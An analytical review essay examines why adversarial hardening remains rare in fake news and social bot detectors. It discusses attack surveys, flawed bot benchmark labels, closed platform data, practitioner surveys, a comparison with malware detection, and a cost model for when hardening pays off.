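In 2021 Cresci and colleagues described adversarial methods as still in their infancy in fake news and bot detection. They cited a chart of the growth in such work, but did not explain in the text how they searched for papers or which ones they counted. Their claim is consistent with a survey from the same year by Alsmadi and colleagues, which lists nine works on attacks that alter single characters, only one of which targets fake news detection.

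### More attacks, few hardened detectors

Attacks are no longer scarce. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) identifies 38 attacks on automated fact-checkers that alter or invent claims, and 13 that tamper with the evidence. After one attack that only rewrites a claim in casual language, a search tool found 72.2% of the relevant documents, down from 90%. Liu and colleagues still call the field underexplored, and their count leaves out attacks on detectors that judge a news item without looking up evidence.

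Defences are much rarer than attacks. In their 2026 survey of misinformation and language models, Wei and colleagues sort attacks on the social context of news into seven groups and found no targeted defences for four of them. They cite more than 240 works but list only four under adversarial training against altered articles. The revised version of *CogniDir* (Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives only two examples of adversarial training in its review of the field.

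Both counts are too low, because at least six systems published since 2023 train on rewritten articles or hostile comments: SheepDog, AdStyle, AdSent, MANTIS, RADAR and CogniDir. Most fake news detectors are still not hardened this way, but the practice is no longer very unusual.

Bot detection has changed less. According to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), most of the AI defences researchers have proposed against deepfakes and social bots address older kinds of attack, and studies that set an attacking AI against a defending one are still needed. EvoBot and its detector are one of the few examples of such studies. So the 2021 claim still holds for bots, but only in a weaker form for fake news.

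### Unreliable labels

An attack example made from a wrongly labelled item has the wrong label too. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023), Hays, Schutzman and colleagues investigated what detectors learn from 11 public collections of Twitter accounts. They trained decision trees with at most four yes/no questions about an account, and compared them with the best published detector for each collection. In seven of ten comparisons, the tree's accuracy was within five percentage points of the best detector's.

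They then trained a larger model, a random forest, on all the collections but one and tested it on the one left out. The last column of the table gives its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bots and the share of people it classified correctly), which would be 50% for guessing.

| Collection | Questions in the tree | Tree's accuracy | Gap to the best detector | Balanced accuracy when left out of training |
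|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-17 | 1 | 98% | 2 points | 84% |
| Midterm-18 | 1 | 97% | 1 point | 77% |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 5 points | 55% |
| Caverlee-11 | up to 2 | 91% | 8 points | 57% |
| Gilani-17 | up to 3 | 77% | 9 points | 52% |
| RTbust-19 | up to 4 | 71% | 22 points | 53% |

For Cresci-17, which contains the political bots from Rome, asking whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" was enough to tell bots from people. The people in this collection, supposedly a random sample, came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters, which had contacted users who tweeted about earthquakes. For TwiBot-20, the best single question was whether Twitter had verified the account. The collection's creators had started from well-known verified users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

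The collections that scored well when left out of training shared accounts with other collections or came from the same research group. The low scores on the rest may make the data look slightly worse than it is, because Hays and colleagues apparently gave the random forest only four numbers per account, such as follower and tweet counts. But simple decision trees could also identify which collection a bot came from, even among bots of the same type, so each collection seems to cover a small and distinctive group of accounts.

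Suppose a defender generates attack examples against a detector that has learned the earthquake rule. The easiest attack is to have each bot post one tweet about an earthquake. Retraining on these bots would improve the detector by removing the rule, but it wouldn't teach the detector how real operators disguise their accounts.

Several creators of the criticised data and tools replied in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They consider the comparison unfair because it compares a decision tree fitted to a single dataset with detectors meant for all kinds of bot. They also object that Hays and colleagues tested only detectors that learn from labelled accounts, but criticised bot detection in general. Hays and colleagues did not test methods that look for coordinated groups, such as digital DNA.

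These objections narrow the criticism but do not answer it for detectors that learn from labels, which are the ones a defender could retrain on attack examples. The reply concedes that many new detectors still learn at least partly from obsolete accounts, and that researchers disagree about how to label accounts that mix software with human work. It recommends using several independent annotators, publishing the labelling rules, and scoring how automated an account is instead of giving a yes or no.

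Poor labels can't be the whole explanation. Hays and colleagues found 58 papers that used these collections, 26 of them published since 2020, so people built ordinary detectors despite the labels. Fake news collections have similar faults, as Verma's work on the Reuters articles in ISOT showed, but researchers still hardened detectors on them.

### Closed data

Platforms know which accounts they removed and why, but outsiders rarely do. Hays and colleagues point out that platforms keep their removal systems secret and may have reasons to misrepresent how many bots they have. During Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, the company said that bots made up less than 5% of its monetisable users, Musk insisted that the share was much higher, and nobody outside could determine who was right.

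Even published collections become less usable as they age. Some contain only account numbers, so researchers have to download the accounts again from the platform. Hays and colleagues left out two collections of this kind because they had been created so long ago.

Platform data then became harder to get. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data interface, including its programme for academics. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Users must apply for access to Meta's replacement, the Content Library.

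By contrast, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let qualified researchers study publicly accessible data. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data, under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data.

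The law could make attack examples easier to obtain, because one of the purposes for which it permits data requests is assessing how well platforms reduce risks such as manipulation. But a platform may ask the regulator to change a request if the data would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken the security of its service. A platform is likely to object on these grounds to sharing a list of the accounts that its detector caught, with reasons.

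Closed data was probably not the original cause, because Twitter's academic programme was still open and free in 2021, when Cresci and colleagues found so little adversarial work. Most of the hardened fake news detectors appeared after the closures, which was possible because a language model can rewrite published articles without any platform data. Bot research depends much more on platform data, so the closures probably do slow it down. EvoBot, for example, was published in 2025 but was trained on accounts collected in 2022 or earlier.

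### Practitioners have other priorities

A company may also have more urgent problems than attacks on its models. Anderson (2021) contrasted more than 2,300 research papers from six years with a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models (*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*). Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) cite a sample of 28 companies, of which only six were ready to assign staff to making models robust.

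Other surveys suggest that many practitioners know little about the problem. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews by Boenisch and colleagues with 72 practitioners, who had low awareness of such threats and gave priority to making the product work. In Kakkad, Chung and colleagues' own survey, concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. That survey had only 12 participants, so the lack of an association with machine learning could easily be due to chance.

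Practitioners may be unconcerned about attacks partly because outsiders have limited access to their systems. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI. Only 4.1% described a system in which an outsider could inspect the model and send it inputs, as a white-box attack requires. Another 34.6% described one open to black-box attacks. Outsiders typically had either fewer than 100 queries or no limit. Only 4.8% of participants reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, the range that most of the black-box attacks in the comparison needed.

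These figures probably understate the exposure of spam filters and fake-account detectors. The participants came from fields such as healthcare and car manufacturing, and only about one in seven worked in cybersecurity. Anyone can test a social media company's detector by opening an account and seeing whether the company removes it, even though outsiders can't query the detector directly.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues conclude that defenders have not prioritised adversarial defences because real attackers succeed with simple tactics. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also analysed the commercial phishing detector that had been confused by cropped and blurred images, and found that the vast majority of its uncertain cases were unlike anything in its training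 data.

They also describe Facebook's spam detection, which passes messages through several layers that combine machine learning with other checks. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system through repeated queries. Deep learning is most effective at the last layer, which few messages reach. The system delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell what caused a message to fail. Defeating a single model in a laboratory is therefore very different from defeating the whole system.

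In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an algorithm. A criminal would probably rather finish sooner than save queries, but researchers mostly count queries. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences and found that three gave a cost in money and none counted the attacker's working time.

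*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that the most practical attacks on network intrusion detectors are changes that need no knowledge of the model, so defences against gradient-based attacks bring little benefit for the effort they require.

These are good reasons not to use gradients to make attack examples, but much weaker reasons not to train on attack examples at all. A page with a blurred logo, a message that contains "vi@gra" and a false story rewritten in sober prose are all attack examples that can be made without gradients. If real attackers use simple tricks, a defender can easily imitate those tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

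The absence of known incidents is also weak evidence, because a successful evasion leaves an account or message that nobody has flagged, and a defender who does discover it usually can't tell how the attacker found the evasion. The team's presentation ends with "We cannot prove it (yet)" on whether real attackers compute gradients. Attackers can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best ones, much as GenBot did with sequences of posts.

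### Secrecy and the fear of helping attackers

Because companies hide their defences, the published record could make hardening look rarer than it is. Outsiders can't estimate by how much.

Secrecy also makes outside research harder. Apruzzese and colleagues found it difficult to obtain a complete working system for security tests, or to build a realistic imitation. They suggest that companies pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses and publish outlines of their systems. Facebook's descriptions of TIES, Deep Entity Classification and its spam filter show that a company can publish a good deal about a detector without revealing its exact features and thresholds.

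There is less evidence that researchers avoid the subject for fear of helping attackers. The researchers who built Grover and later fake news generators worried about misuse but still published their papers. Half of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed came with public code. Fear of misuse seems to affect what researchers release more than what they study, although projects dropped for this reason would not appear in the literature.

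### The comparison with malware

Malware detectors also face attackers every day, and the companies that make them are just as secretive. A working program that evades antivirus software is arguably more dangerous to publish than a rewritten news story. Yet researchers have trained malware detectors on realistic attack examples several times, and at least one of these studies used part of a commercial product, so secrecy and fear of misuse can't be decisive obstacles.

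Malware writers also have easy alternatives to searching for weak points in a model. Raff and colleagues note that they can use ready-made "packing" tools, which scramble a program's contents. If easy tricks made hardening pointless, this should have discouraged malware researchers too.

The clearest difference is that researchers can run a malicious program to check whether it is harmful, which helps confirm the original label, and whether it still works after someone has altered it. No similar test can show whether an altered social media account would still serve its purpose. Researchers can also collect malicious programs without depending on a single platform.

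Malware detectors are also easier to attack in one respect, because antivirus companies install them on customers' computers. Raff and colleagues describe how attackers could take apart the antivirus product Cylance, extract text from its list of trusted programs and insert that text into malicious files, which Cylance then classified as harmless. This is Lowd and Meek's good-word attack with program text instead of words. Hardening the model was reportedly part of the fix, and Raff and colleagues consider it one of the few fixes that would have worked. A social media company keeps its detector on its own servers, so it has less reason to expect such a precise attack.

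The comparison thus favours the explanations that attack examples with trustworthy labels are hard to make and that access to real cases is limited. It is limited evidence, though, because Pierazzi and colleagues also found few papers on malware.

Recent work on fake news supports the same conclusion. Hardened fake news detectors multiplied once language models could rewrite a whole article and, in most cases, keep its claims. Defenders could then make thousands of plausible examples in an afternoon, although the labels in the original collections had not improved and platforms had become less open. No comparable tool exists for generating complete accounts, with followers, timing and a purpose, and hardened bot detectors are still rare. General enthusiasm for language models may explain part of the growth in fake news detectors, but it would not explain why hardened bot detectors lag behind.

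### When it makes sense not to harden

Raff and colleagues, whose lead author works for the security company CrowdStrike, defend the scarcity in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They calculate how much ordinary accuracy a defender can afford to give up. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the normal model, $p$ the share of all inputs that are attacks and $z$ the accuracy lost through hardening. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, and that the hardened model does as well on attacks as on anything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

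$$z = pA$$

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, hardening it against them is worthwhile only if this lowers its accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points, ignoring the extra cost of training. Hardening often lowers accuracy by more than that, so Raff and colleagues advise most companies against it.

The result depends heavily on what an error costs. If a successful attack does $k$ times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the same assumptions give

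$$z = \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

With $k = 10$ and the other figures unchanged, the defender can accept a loss of 8.7 points instead of 0.95. For a bank, one organised fraud may well cost ten times as much as one wrongly blocked payment. For a social network, missing one fake account may do less harm than suspending a real person, which would put $k$ below 1 and make hardening harder to justify.

Suppose a platform checks 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are bots, and 20 of the bots are disguised. Attacks then make up 2% of the inputs, and if all errors are equally harmful, hardening breaks even when it loses 1.9 points on unaltered accounts. If the hardened detector still misses half of the disguised bots, as many of those tested do, the break-even loss falls to about 1 point. Training on synonyms lowered the score of a classifier of offensive tweets by 2.6 points, which would be too much. The commercial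 malware model and MANTIS lost nothing on unaltered items, so by this calculation hardening them is worthwhile unless the training itself is too expensive.

Raff and colleagues recommend several cheaper measures. A company can require a credit card or other proof of identity at sign-up, add handwritten rules, and check a random sample of decisions by hand to estimate how common attacks are. It can also retrain its model often, so that attacks stop working soon after someone develops them. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) likewise describes evasion as especially impractical against models that keep changing.

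Deep Entity Classification is the best evidence for this view, since Facebook saw no sign of operators adapting to its hard-to-fake features. A defender who has such features has good reason to use them before generating attack examples to train on.

But the paper's analysis doesn't fully support its title. Raff and colleagues assess nine combinations of attack and attacker, and rate only two as realistic enough for a robust model to be an important defence. Both are evasion by outsiders with limited knowledge, which spam filters and fake-account detectors ordinarily face. Identity checks also do little against false articles, because anybody can publish one on their own website.

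Retraining on real attacks is also limited, because a detector can learn only from attacks that somebody has noticed. The newer Twitter bots fooled both the platform and most human judges, so any that entered the training data would have been labeled as people. In the REPLICANT experiments on Android malware, hardened detectors stayed robust through monthly updates only when those updates included new attack examples.
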